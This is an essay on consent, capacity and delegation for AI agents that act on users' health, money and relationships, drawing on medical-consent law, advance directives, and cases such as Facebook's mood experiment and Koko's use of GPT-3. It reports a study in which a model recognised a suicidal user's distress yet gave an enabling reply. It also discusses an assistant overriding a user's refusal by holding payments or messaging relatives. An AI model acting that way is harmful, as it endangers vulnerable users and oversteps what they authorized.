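# Consent and delegation for AI assistants that act on a user's wellbeing

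## What does it mean for an assistant to act on a user's wellbeing?

Until recently, AI assistants mostly replied with text. Many now also work as agents, which means they take actions through tools such as email, a calendar or a payment card. An agent with those tools can book a doctor's appointment, hold back a payment, cancel a trip or write to a friend. These actions affect the user's wellbeing, meaning their health and safety, and the money and relationships that both depend on.

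OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, launched personal agents called "dots" in September 2026. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post, describes agents that work around the clock on their own cloud computers, connect to more than 4,000 apps and take instructions by text message. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their jobs. At first only Pro subscribers could use them, but Plus subscribers worldwide have had access since 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT users also discuss suicide or self-harm with it, more than a million of them each week, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) based on figures that OpenAI released in 2025.

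Being able to do something does not make it permissible. A neighbour with a spare key can enter the house at any hour, but she may do so only with the owner's permission or in an emergency. Authorization is the general word for whatever makes it permissible to act on someone's affairs: their consent, authority they delegated, or a legal power.

### Answering and acting

Money gives the clearest example of the difference between answering a user and acting on the user's situation. In May 2026, OpenAI let some ChatGPT users connect their bank accounts. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT could then see balances, transactions, investments and debts but could not change anything in the accounts. According to an OpenAI help page, it cannot move money, pay bills or make trades. In the launch post's sample conversation, ChatGPT draws up a savings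 plan that includes waiting 24 hours before any purchase over $75. The plan is an answer, because the user's card still works if the user forgets or rejects the rule. If an agent controlled the card, the same rule would restrict what the user could buy that day.

Answers can also cause harm. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train language models for users' long-term wellbeing, points out that a reply to someone seeking emotional support can shape their beliefs, decisions and reliance on the model after the conversation ends. A chatbot that praises a reckless plan may do more damage than an agent that cancels a dinner booking. But the user still has to act on an answer and has a chance to reconsider first, whereas an agent's action changes the user's situation whether or not they think about it.

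### A scale of acts

Several kinds of act lie between an ordinary reply and a bank transfer. They form a rough scale:

1. Changing the tone or content of a reply. A user writes in great excitement at three in the morning, and the assistant answers calmly instead of matching the excitement.
2. Suggesting help. The assistant gives the number of a crisis helpline.
3. Pressing after a refusal. The user has said no to seeing a doctor, and the assistant raises it again the next morning.
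4. Restricting or delaying something. The assistant holds a large payment for a day before it goes out.
5. Telling another person. The assistant texts the user's brother that she has not slept.
6. Acting on money, messages or appointments. The assistant cancels a holiday booking and asks for the deposit back.

The scale orders acts by how far they reach beyond the conversation, which only loosely matches how serious they are. In one use OpenAI advertises for dots, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Hardly anyone would mind this, although it is at the far end of the scale because it involves money. The text to the brother comes earlier on the scale but could damage family relationships for years.

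In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose agents that focus mainly on a person's changing state, whereas most agents are built around tasks. They divide the range of acts more finely, into ten types, from informing and reminding through nudging and protecting to escalating and executing. They note that these types differ in intensity, reversibility and the authority they require. The agents may also stay silent or ask the person what is going on.

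Permission is relevant even to mild actions, such as giving advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot conversations can disempower users, has a category for replies in which the assistant asks before weighing in, for instance whether the user wants advice or "just a sounding board".

The right step also depends on the kind of trouble. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for humanlike chatbots, recommends that in acute physical danger the chatbot interrupt the conversation, say plainly that the situation is urgent and tell the user how to get emergency help. For a lasting burden, such as pain someone has lived with for years, it recommends support without judgement and no automatic referral to crisis services.

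### Kinds of authorization

In the simplest kind of consent, the user sees what the agent proposes and agrees to that one act. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for agents, works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan. American Plus subscribers got the feature in December and still had to approve purchases, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). A fingerprint shows that the user was there and agreed, but informed consent also requires that the person agrees freely, is able to decide and understands the proposal.

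Standing authorization is permission that a user gives once, in advance, for a class of later acts, such as paying any electricity bill under $200. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes similar plans, with spending caps, merchant restrictions and settings for when the agent needs approval. Outside payments, dots already rely partly on standing authorization, since users define what the agents may do on their own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At the "approver" level, the agent turns to the user only when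 it fails, meets a high risk or needs approval, and the user may specify in advance when it should ask.

Someone who delegates authority also hands over some of the decisions. For example, a person who signs a power of attorney before a long hospital stay chooses someone and trusts their judgement, within limits, instead of listing every bill. With an AI agent, the line between a rule and a delegation is blurry. The instruction "keep my spending sensible" looks like a rule, but the agent must use judgement every time it applies it.

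Presumed consent is a guess about what a person would agree to if someone could ask them. Doctors rely on it when an unconscious patient arrives in the emergency room. It is a weak justification for an assistant to act, because the assistant can usually ask the user, and it has little basis for presuming consent if the user has just refused.

Some legal powers to act on a person's wellbeing do not require that person's consent. In many countries, the law lets doctors, police officers or courts detain someone for psychiatric assessment under stated conditions. These powers belong to particular offices, and an assistant does not gain them by having a user's trust or access to the user's bank account.

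### When authorization matters more

An agent has to get permission right before it does something that nobody can reverse. If it holds a payment overnight by mistake, the payment can go out in the morning, probably with no more harm than annoyance. But if it messages an employer about the user's breakdown, the employer will remember even if the agent deletes the message.

Disclosure to others is usually irreversible in this way, and it involves another person. The brother who gets the text learns something about his sister that she may not have wanted him to know, and he may feel obliged to act on it. Her permission covers what the assistant tells him but not what he does next.

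Every kind of consent is harder to rely on when the user's capacity, meaning her ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, is in doubt. People tend to notice this only with refusals, but if a user is too ill for her "no" to count, her approval of a $4,000 purchase may not count either. Behaviour alone seldom resolves the doubt. Ding and colleagues begin with an older adult who misses a dose of medicine and may have forgotten, be confused, be suffering side effects or have refused the drug on purpose. Another reminder would help someone who forgot but badger someone who refused.

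The hardest case is when an act that looks protective conflicts with what the user says now. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which examines how language models respond to users in distress or delusion, simulates a 61-year-old widow, a retired teacher who lives alone in rural Vermont. She has stopped refilling her blood pressure medication, speaks of no longer fighting, and asks the model to confirm that it will not call anyone. An assistant should normally respect such a request, since people are entitled to decide whom it contacts about them. The researchers had the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, estimate her distress and then added the estimate to its instructions. It rated her distress "moderate" because she intended to die and had taken concrete steps towards it, yet it gave a reply that the researchers class as enabling. One simulated conversation cannot show how often this happens, but it does show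 that a model can detect a danger and still respond badly to it.

### The assistant and the company that runs it

People who ask what ChatGPT did often don't distinguish the assistant from the company that runs it. The assistant replies and uses tools during a conversation or task. The company trains it, decides which tools it has, may monitor conversations for signs of danger, and employs people who can act on what they find. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how both take part in Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert someone the user has named. ChatGPT tells the user that an alert may follow and encourages them to contact that person themselves. OpenAI's automated monitoring flags the conversation, and its trained staff decide whether to send the alert.

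Permission given to the assistant does not necessarily extend to the company, or the reverse. Someone who lets an assistant read her messages to sort out her calendar has not clearly agreed that the company's staff may read them for signs of illness. If she tells the assistant to drop a subject, she is still enrolled in any alert scheme she joined in the settings. The company also sets limits that no user can lift. For example, the finance feature of May 2026 would not pay a bill, even if a user clearly asked it to. The company also has its own interests, such as limiting its legal liability, which can push it to intervene when the user would rather it did not, or to stay out when the user has asked for help.

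### An invented case: Dana

Dana is an invented person with bipolar disorder, a condition in which periods of depression alternate with periods of mania, when mood and energy run far above a person's normal. Sleeping very little and spending recklessly are common signs of mania, and Dana has experienced both. Her assistant has access to her messages, calendar and bank account. While she is well, she asks it to step in if the sleeplessness and heavy spending return. She does not say how it should step in or what should happen if she objects.

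Weeks later the pattern returns. Dana sends messages through the night for most of a week, and her bank account shows one large purchase after another. The assistant mentions this and reminds her of her earlier request. She replies that she feels better than she has in years, and tells it to stop.

The assistant could technically take any action on the scale. It could answer gently and do nothing more. It could also suggest that she ring her psychiatrist, repeat the suggestion after she says no, hold the next payment until morning, write to her sister, or cancel any orders the shops still allow it to.

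The assistant's evidence is weaker than it looks, because it has no record of Dana's sleep, only the times of her messages. Ding and colleagues treat a late-night message as weak evidence on its own, but as more meaningful when several such signs together differ from what is usual for that person. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates the scene, which an outsider can observe, from the context, which is what the scene means to the person in it. Their model is conceptual and they have not tested it, but the distinction fits Dana well, because someone opening a shop would also have late nights and make large purchases. Jung and colleagues would have agents let users defer, reject or modify whatever the agent suggests. On that principle, the assistant would drop the matter when Dana said "stop", but she had asked beforehand for something that might have to continue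 even after she said it.

Dana's earlier request is a form of authorization. It is standing authorization if "step in" refers to a class of acts, and closer to delegation if she meant to let the assistant choose what to do. It is not clearly a self-binding directive (an advance instruction to override its author's later refusal in stated conditions), because Dana never mentioned refusing. Her diagnosis does not settle whether she has the capacity to end the arrangement today. It is also unclear whether "stop" means that the assistant should stop mentioning her sleep, stop monitoring it, or drop the arrangement altogether.

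## What does informed consent require, and can an assistant obtain it?

Dana gave her permission in a single sentence, typed while she was well. Doctors and courts have long had to judge whether a patient's permission is good enough, because surgery can have drastic effects. The standard courts developed, informed consent, has become much more demanding over the past century.

### How courts built the doctrine

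Mary Schloendorff went into New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Her doctors found a lump and proposed to examine it while she was under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination and told several people that there must be no operation, but a surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene and lost some of her fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914) that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He held that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency. Schloendorff still lost because she had sued the hospital, and Cardozo reasoned that its surgeons followed their own profession and were not its servants. A company that runs an assistant would struggle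 to use that argument, since the assistant has no separate profession.

The ruling gave legal force to a patient's refusal but required little for consent to be valid. The LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent* calls this kind of consent "bare bones". The patient had to know what the procedure was, but the surgeon did not have to explain its risks.

That began to change in 1957, the year in which Katz and Holder, in *Informed Consent*, place the doctrine's arrival in American case law. Doctors at Stanford had injected a contrast dye into Martin Salgo's aorta for an X-ray, and he woke the next morning with permanently paralysed legs. They admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. In the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, the judges said that a doctor is liable for withholding facts the patient needs for "an intelligent consent", and may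 not play down known dangers to win agreement. They also gave doctors some discretion over how much to tell a frightened patient, provided it was consistent with "full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". It is hard to see how a doctor could do both. (Salgo's own award of $213,355 did not survive, mainly because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on negligence.)

Most American courts let the medical profession decide what doctors could leave out, requiring them to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. The D.C. Circuit rejected this standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist, had back pain, and his surgeon proposed an operation without mentioning that about one in a hundred such operations led to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether it was serious, the surgeon said it was no more serious than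 any other operation. Within days, after a fall from his hospital bed, Canterbury was paralysed from the waist down. The surgeon testified that mentioning the risk might have deterred patients from surgery they needed. The judges held that the patient's need for information determines what a doctor must disclose, and that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it. A doctor could withhold information if disclosing it threatened to harm the patient, but not because the patient might refuse treatment.

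The UK Supreme Court did not adopt the reasonable-person test until 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in 1999 to a son with cerebral palsy after complications during delivery. Her obstetrician knew of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, but had a policy of not mentioning it because women would then ask for caesareans. The court ruled that the obstetrician should have told Montgomery. It also added a second part to the test from Australian law, under which a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. The judges said the doctor's role involves dialogue with the patient, and that bombarding her with technical detail or "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form" does not fulfil it.

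The second part of the *Montgomery* test would be demanding for an assistant with a long memory. A surgeon may have met a patient only twice, but an assistant that has handled a woman's messages for a year may hold clear evidence that she and her sister fell out over their mother's funeral. If its maker asked her to agree to "family alerts" without pointing out that the sister was on the list, the maker could hardly claim that nobody knew she would mind. A company may also fear that users will switch off a protective feature if they learn how often it raises false alarms, but on the court's reasoning in *Canterbury*, that is why it should tell them.

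### What makes a consent valid

Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry, list seven components of consent. Five of them matter most here:

- **Disclosure.** The person asking for consent gives the facts that bear on the decision.
- **Understanding.** The person deciding grasps those facts.
- **Voluntariness.** Nobody else controls the decision by threats, deceit or the like.
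- **Capacity.** The person is able to make this decision now.
- **Authorization.** The person actually gives permission, and knows that this is what they are doing.

Doctors have often equated informed consent with informing the patient. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American physicians mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment when asked what informed consent meant to them. Just 9% of answers to a related question mentioned the patient making a choice. An assistant that says "I'll text your brother if I get worried" and carries on when the user changes the subject has likewise informed her without getting her authorization.

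Voluntariness is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. Medical practice is stricter. If a doctor invites her own patient into a study and the patient fears worse care for refusing, many would doubt that the consent was voluntary, even though the doctor threatened nothing. Someone whose assistant already runs her email and calendar might have a similar fear about refusing a new monitoring feature. The company can easily address this by making the feature separate and saying clearly that everything else will work without it.

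*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorization, which a person gives when she intentionally permits something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Yielding or going along does not count. The second is permission that satisfies an institution's rules, whatever they are, as when the required person signs a hospital's consent form.

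Real authorization and formally valid consent can each exist without the other. A thoughtful 15-year-old may fully understand an operation and want it, yet in many places her signature has no legal effect. An exhausted adult may sign a form she has not read, and the hospital will treat it as valid. Institutions need formally valid consent because a hospital or a software company with millions of users cannot check what each person understands and wants. Beauchamp and Faden accept this and allow institutions to weigh cost and efficiency when they write their rules, but they hold that real authorization is the benchmark for judging those rules. On that view, a company can use a log entry showing that a user tapped "agree" to prove that it followed its procedure, but it must still show that the procedure tends to produce real authorization.

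### How people test capacity

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) opens with a 75-year-old woman who has diabetes and a gangrenous foot. She refuses an amputation, saying that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor has noticed growing confusion over the past year and thinks she may be depressed. He has to decide whether to accept her refusal.

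*Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988) describes four abilities that doctors usually check. The first is communicating a choice, which the woman can clearly do. The doctor would then check whether she understands the facts, for instance by asking her to explain the proposed surgery in her own words. He would also check whether she appreciates that the facts apply to her, which means accepting that it is her foot and that she will probably die without surgery. Finally, he would check whether she can reason with the information by comparing the options in light of what she cares about. A patient can have all four abilities and still make a choice that horrifies her doctors.

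English law is similar. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The inability must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and it must concern the particular decision at the time it needs to be made. Someone may therefore be able to choose her lunch but not to sell her house, or be unable to make a decision on Monday but able to make it on Friday. The law presumes that everyone aged 16 or over has capacity, according to Cardiff University's information for students. A diagnosis, or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions, is not enough to establish that someone lacks it.

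The Act does not list appreciation, but judges use it anyway. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (2021) analysed court judgments and sorted the reasons judges gave into nine main categories, of which appreciation was the largest.

Appreciation is also the ability that depression most often damages, according to *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013), a review of 17 publications. A depressed patient may repeat every fact about a treatment and give sensible reasons for refusing it, yet be unable to believe that it could help her. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers assessed 67 inpatients with depression using a structured interview and judged that 31% lacked capacity to decide on treatment. In another, doctors relied on their unstructured impressions of 35 depressed inpatients and judged that only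 one lacked capacity. The two groups may have differed in how ill they were, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that even doctors who meet their patients face to face can miss a lot if they do not ask the right questions.

A chat log usually contains even less. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (2025) reviews the instruments clinicians use to have a person explain the illness, the options and the risks, say whether she accepts that she is ill, and predict what will follow from her choice. An ordinary log contains only a choice and perhaps a reason. A reader cannot tell whether the user understood the explanation or skimmed it, whether she will remember it in an hour, or whether someone else is typing. Fluent messages are weak evidence of capacity, for the reason Hindmarch and colleagues give about depressed patients, and an erratic message at 3 a.m. is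 also weak evidence of incapacity.

An assistant could get better evidence of a user's capacity by asking questions. Before making a large transfer, it might ask, "If this money goes tonight, what will you have left for rent?" That is close to a question from a real capacity test, and a confused answer would be a good reason to slow down. But a person would still have to judge the answers, and Appelbaum and Grisso point out that only a court can formally find someone incompetent.

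### How much people understand when they sign

Medical research is the best place to look for evidence on understanding, because researchers have to explain a trial to each participant and obtain written consent. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that tested what participants or their guardians understood.

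| What the person had to understand | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Voluntary nature of taking part | 74.7% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomization (that chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, and understanding had not improved in 30 years. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (2021), found even lower levels of understanding, and only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of what they had agreed to.

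These figures probably understate what people knew when they signed. Some of the studies questioned participants months or years later, so they measured memory as well as understanding. The results also varied a good deal between studies. But about a quarter of trial participants did not understand that they could leave, even though a doctor or nurse had often gone through the form with them. People who scroll past an app's terms are unlikely to do better.

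Forgetting matters for standing authorization because users cannot withdraw a permission they do not remember giving. A user who agrees in March to let an agent alert her brother may have forgotten by October. A company could repeat the explanation from time to time, but each reminder adds to the prompts that users learn to ignore.

An assistant has some advantages in obtaining informed consent. One objection to the duty in *Montgomery* was that doctors lack the time for such conversations, whereas an assistant can talk for as long as the user is willing. It can explain the arrangement in her first language, ask her to restate it in her own words, and try again the next day if she gets it wrong. None of this helps if the explanation is inaccurate, and an assistant may describe its own tools and triggers wrongly. A sensible company would have people write and check the core facts and leave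 the assistant to explain them.

### Does anyone have to understand everything?

Beauchamp and Faden require only substantial understanding for informed consent, because almost nobody has ever consented with complete understanding. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill went further in their 2007 book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* by starting from the purpose of consent.

They argue that people already owe one another duties, such as not cutting each other open, reading each other's letters or passing on each other's secrets. Consent sets aside one of these duties for a particular party and purpose, and leaves the rest in force. A patient who agrees to surgery waives the surgeon's duty not to cut her, but he still may not lie to her. She needs to know which duty she is waiving, the surgeon must speak honestly and intelligibly, and it must be easy for her to find out more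 if she wants to. She does not need a complete description of what will happen, which is impossible because anyone can always add detail, such as which needle or vein the surgeon will use.

Critics object that this asks too little. If Manson and O'Neill's aim is to prevent deceit and coercion, a doctor who explains a treatment honestly and clearly has done enough, even if the patient has plainly misunderstood a serious risk. Most people think she should try again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection and the reply that other reasons for consent, such as protecting the patient's health, can explain her duty to try again. The reply seems right, but it implies that preventing deceit and coercion is only part of what consent is for.

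Suppose a company relies on a line in its terms of service saying that the assistant "may take steps to support your wellbeing". A user who clicks "accept" has consented in Faden and Beauchamp's second sense, because she did what the company's rules required, but almost certainly not in their first. She probably did not read the line, and even if she did, she could not have worked out from it that the assistant might hold back her rent.

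Manson and O'Neill require less detail, so the terms are more likely to meet their standard. The terms need not list every message or payment, but the user has to be able to tell which duty she is waiving. "Steps to support your wellbeing" could cover anything from a gentler tone, which sets aside hardly any duty, to a phone call to her employer, which sets aside a duty of confidence that most people take very seriously. So that wording doesn't meet their standard either, though a more specific request could. For example, "If you seem to be in danger, may I text Tom? I would tell him that I am worried and nothing else" names the duty, the person and the limit, and the user can ask questions before answering. With a check that she had understood it, the same request could satisfy Faden and Beauchamp as well. A company would also have to meet the separate rules in data-protection law on consent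 to the use of personal information.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for a week. It left out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Comparison groups had posts left out at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers counted emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite pattern. The effect was tiny, and counting words is a crude way to measure feelings.

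Nobody asked the users first. The paper stated that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which every user agrees, "constituting informed consent for this research". After an outcry, Kramer wrote that the team had wanted to examine a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel bad or left out, and he apologized for the way the paper had described the research. Facebook's defenders pointed out that the company filters the feed all the time and that the missing posts remained visible on friends' own pages. The journal's editor published an expression of concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

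The defence about filtering is partly persuasive. American rules let an ethics board waive consent for some minimal-risk research, and a board might have done so here. People outside the company could then have checked that decision. The claim that users had consented is much weaker, because it treats permission in Faden and Beauchamp's second sense as permission in the first. Users had agreed that Facebook could use their information, but not that it could try to alter their moods.

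### Koko and GPT-3

Koko runs an online service where people in distress post a short message and a volunteer replies anonymously. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. GPT-3 drafted replies, and the volunteers could send, edit or ignore them. The trial covered about 30,000 messages. Morris reported that people rated the messages written with GPT-3 significantly higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. This was not a controlled comparison, because volunteers chose when to use a draft. Koko soon withdrew the feature despite the higher ratings. Morris wrote that it "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

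Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that Koko had not secretly paired people with GPT-3 to chat, and that the feature was opt-in and people knew about it. He also argued that the trial would have been exempt from the usual research requirements, because the volunteers could decline the drafts, the data were anonymous and Koko had no plan to publish. But he had first said that people "learned" of the machine's role, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had known all along.

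The volunteers agreed to use a writing aid, but their choice does not settle whether there was informed consent, because the people whose feelings were at stake were the ones reading the replies. Whether a person had come up with the words seems to have mattered a great deal to those readers, if Morris was right about how they reacted. That makes the source of the words a material fact by the standard of *Canterbury*, even though the messages were popular and nobody has shown that they did harm.

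### What Dana agreed to

There is little reason to doubt Dana's capacity when she made her request, and the idea was her own. But she lacked information, because the assistant did not tell her which acts "step in" might include, how easily it could mistake a busy fortnight for mania, or what her sister would learn from a message. It could have explained all this in five minutes and asked for a separate answer on each act.

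As things stand, her sentence covers the reminder the assistant has already given her, and it might also cover suggesting that she call her psychiatrist. It is doubtful that it covers holding a payment, because she never mentioned her money being out of her control, even for a night. Writing to her sister goes beyond what she agreed to on either account of consent, because nothing she said waived the assistant's duty to keep her affairs private.

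Dana then told the assistant to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when an adult with capacity refuses a substantial intervention in their body or private life, the refusal usually stands, even if they had repeatedly agreed before. The assistant should start by presuming that Dana has capacity, and neither her diagnosis nor her recent behaviour is enough on its own to rebut that presumption.

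The assistant may still ask the user how much she meant "stop" to cover, because refusal, like consent, requires understanding. It may also ask whether she remembers why she made the arrangement and whether this could be the start of an episode. The last question is useful because, according to Hindmarch and colleagues, a patient's insight into her illness is a poor test of capacity in depression but a more useful one in mania. If she answers that she has thought about it, that the purchases are stock for a shop and that she would rather manage on her own, the assistant has no grounds for carrying on. If she cannot relate the questions to herself at all, her capacity is in real doubt, but she still has not consented to anything more. Permission for the next step would have to come from what she arranged earlier, from someone with authority to decide for her, or from the law.

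## Can people authorize in advance what they may later refuse?

Dana asked for help while she was well and refused it weeks later. Normally the later decision takes precedence. The main exception is the advance directive, a document in which people state what others should do, or who should decide, if they lose the capacity to make decisions.

### Living wills, proxies and psychiatric directives

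A living will contains instructions about medical treatment, usually near the end of life, such as a refusal of ventilation after permanent loss of consciousness. A health-care proxy, or agent, is someone the patient appoints to decide for her. A psychiatric advance directive covers mental health crises and can contain both instructions and an appointment. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psychiatric Advance Directives* lists typical contents: which drugs the patient will accept, which hospital she prefers, and whom the staff should notify. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, describes a template tried by seven California counties that also covers what calms the person down, such as music.

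A person must have capacity when she signs a directive. Washington State also requires the directive to be written, dated and signed, with either two witnesses or a notary. According to the Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis ESSB 5370* (2021), the state restricts who may be a witness or an agent, mainly to exclude people with conflicts of interest. A company that helped a user write a directive authorizing its own product to act would have such a conflict.

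A signed directive takes effect only when a clinician finds that the patient lacks capacity, and it stops applying when she recovers. In Washington, the finding must come from a court or from two professionals, at least one of whom has examined the patient in person. Dana's assistant, by contrast, had only the times of her messages and a list of purchases.

Countries have different rules for overriding a directive. German doctors must honour a valid refusal of treatment even if they think it is bad for the patient. In England a written refusal also binds doctors, unless they have detained the patient under the Mental Health Act. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) describes a similar exception in Dutch law for people with a mental health condition who pose a risk of serious harm. A Dutch patient's advance refusal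 of chemotherapy is therefore harder to override than her advance refusal of antipsychotic drugs.

The rules on revoking a directive matter most for Dana. Most American states let a patient revoke an ordinary medical directive for as long as she can communicate, even if her capacity is impaired. That is a sensible precaution when the directive refuses life support and the patient is now pleading for it, but it also lets someone with bipolar disorder cancel her plan for a manic episode during one. Many states have therefore passed separate laws for psychiatric directives, which the patient can revoke only while she has capacity. The American Psychiatric Association counted 25 such states in 2023.

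### Tying oneself to the mast

An ordinary psychiatric directive mostly guides staff who are already treating someone. In a self-binding directive, a person also asks staff to admit and treat her against her will, under conditions she has set. People often call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

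The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the law in Germany and in England and Wales. A Dutch patient must be at least 16 and must write the directive with the professional who treats her, and an independent doctor must confirm her capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for ending it. She can then get help at the first warning signs, before she is ill enough for ordinary compulsory admission.

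The law has been disappointing in practice. Staff still need legal authorization before they use a directive, which can take more than four weeks. That is too slow to help a person in a manic episode who could spend her savings in an afternoon. A Dutch interview study that shares the comparison's main title, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very few people have completed a directive and that clinicians rarely use one to provide compulsory care.

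Washington lets people choose whether they can revoke a directive while incapacitated. In *Chapter 71.32 RCW* (2023), the Washington State Legislature found that people with behavioural health disorders differ on whether they want this power. Suppose a woman gives it up and consents in advance to a hospital stay, but refuses to go in when the time comes. According to a summary of the provision, *Wash. Rev. Code § 71.32.140*, the hospital may still admit her if a doctor or nurse practitioner on its staff evaluates her and finds her incapacitated, her agent consents, and the clinician determines in writing that she needs treatment or evaluation.

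But the hospital cannot hold her there under the directive. If she asks to leave and also does something that shows she means it, the staff must discharge her and may not restrain her, according to the Washington State Legislature. They can detain her only through civil commitment, which has its own criteria and does not depend on her earlier consent.

Neither law gives much support to an app setting such as "ignore me if I object". Both require a professional to judge the author's condition when the document would be applied, and the Dutch law also requires an independent check when she signs. Even with these protections, Washington does not let anyone use force based on the document alone.

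### Dworkin, Dresser and Margo

Philosophers have mostly used one woman's case to argue about whether an earlier wish should ever override a present one. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described a 54-year-old patient with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo. She read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She repeatedly painted the same simple shapes, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

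The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagined that years earlier, while fully capable, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Dworkin's view implies that if she now caught pneumonia, curing it with antibiotics would violate her autonomy, however much she enjoys her days.

Dworkin's argument depends on the idea that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejected the common view that it matters because people know best what is good for them, since we respect people's choices even when they plainly act against their own interests, as smokers do. In his view, Margo can no longer shape her life in this way, so her present wishes lack the authority of a capable person's choices. Her earlier decision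 has that authority, and no capable person has revoked it. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin made a further argument about Margo's welfare. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or avoiding pain, and critical interests, which concern whether their life as a whole goes well by their own standards. A scholar who prized her independence might think that ten years of contented dementia would spoil the life she had made. Dworkin held that her critical interests survive even after she has forgotten them. He allowed that others might have good reasons to save Margo anyway, but he said they could not claim to be respecting her autonomy.

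Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1995. She doubted that most people see their lives as a story that needs the right ending. Many take life as it comes and care about their experiences at least as much as about any overall shape. She also pointed out that people write directives about dementia with little idea of what it is like. Patients talk to a doctor before consenting to surgery and can back out, but a person may write a dementia directive without talking to anyone, and can no longer reconsider it by the time it applies. Above all, Dresser thought that decisions about Margo should serve Margo as she is now. Margo enjoys her life and does not remember the convictions for which it would be cut short.

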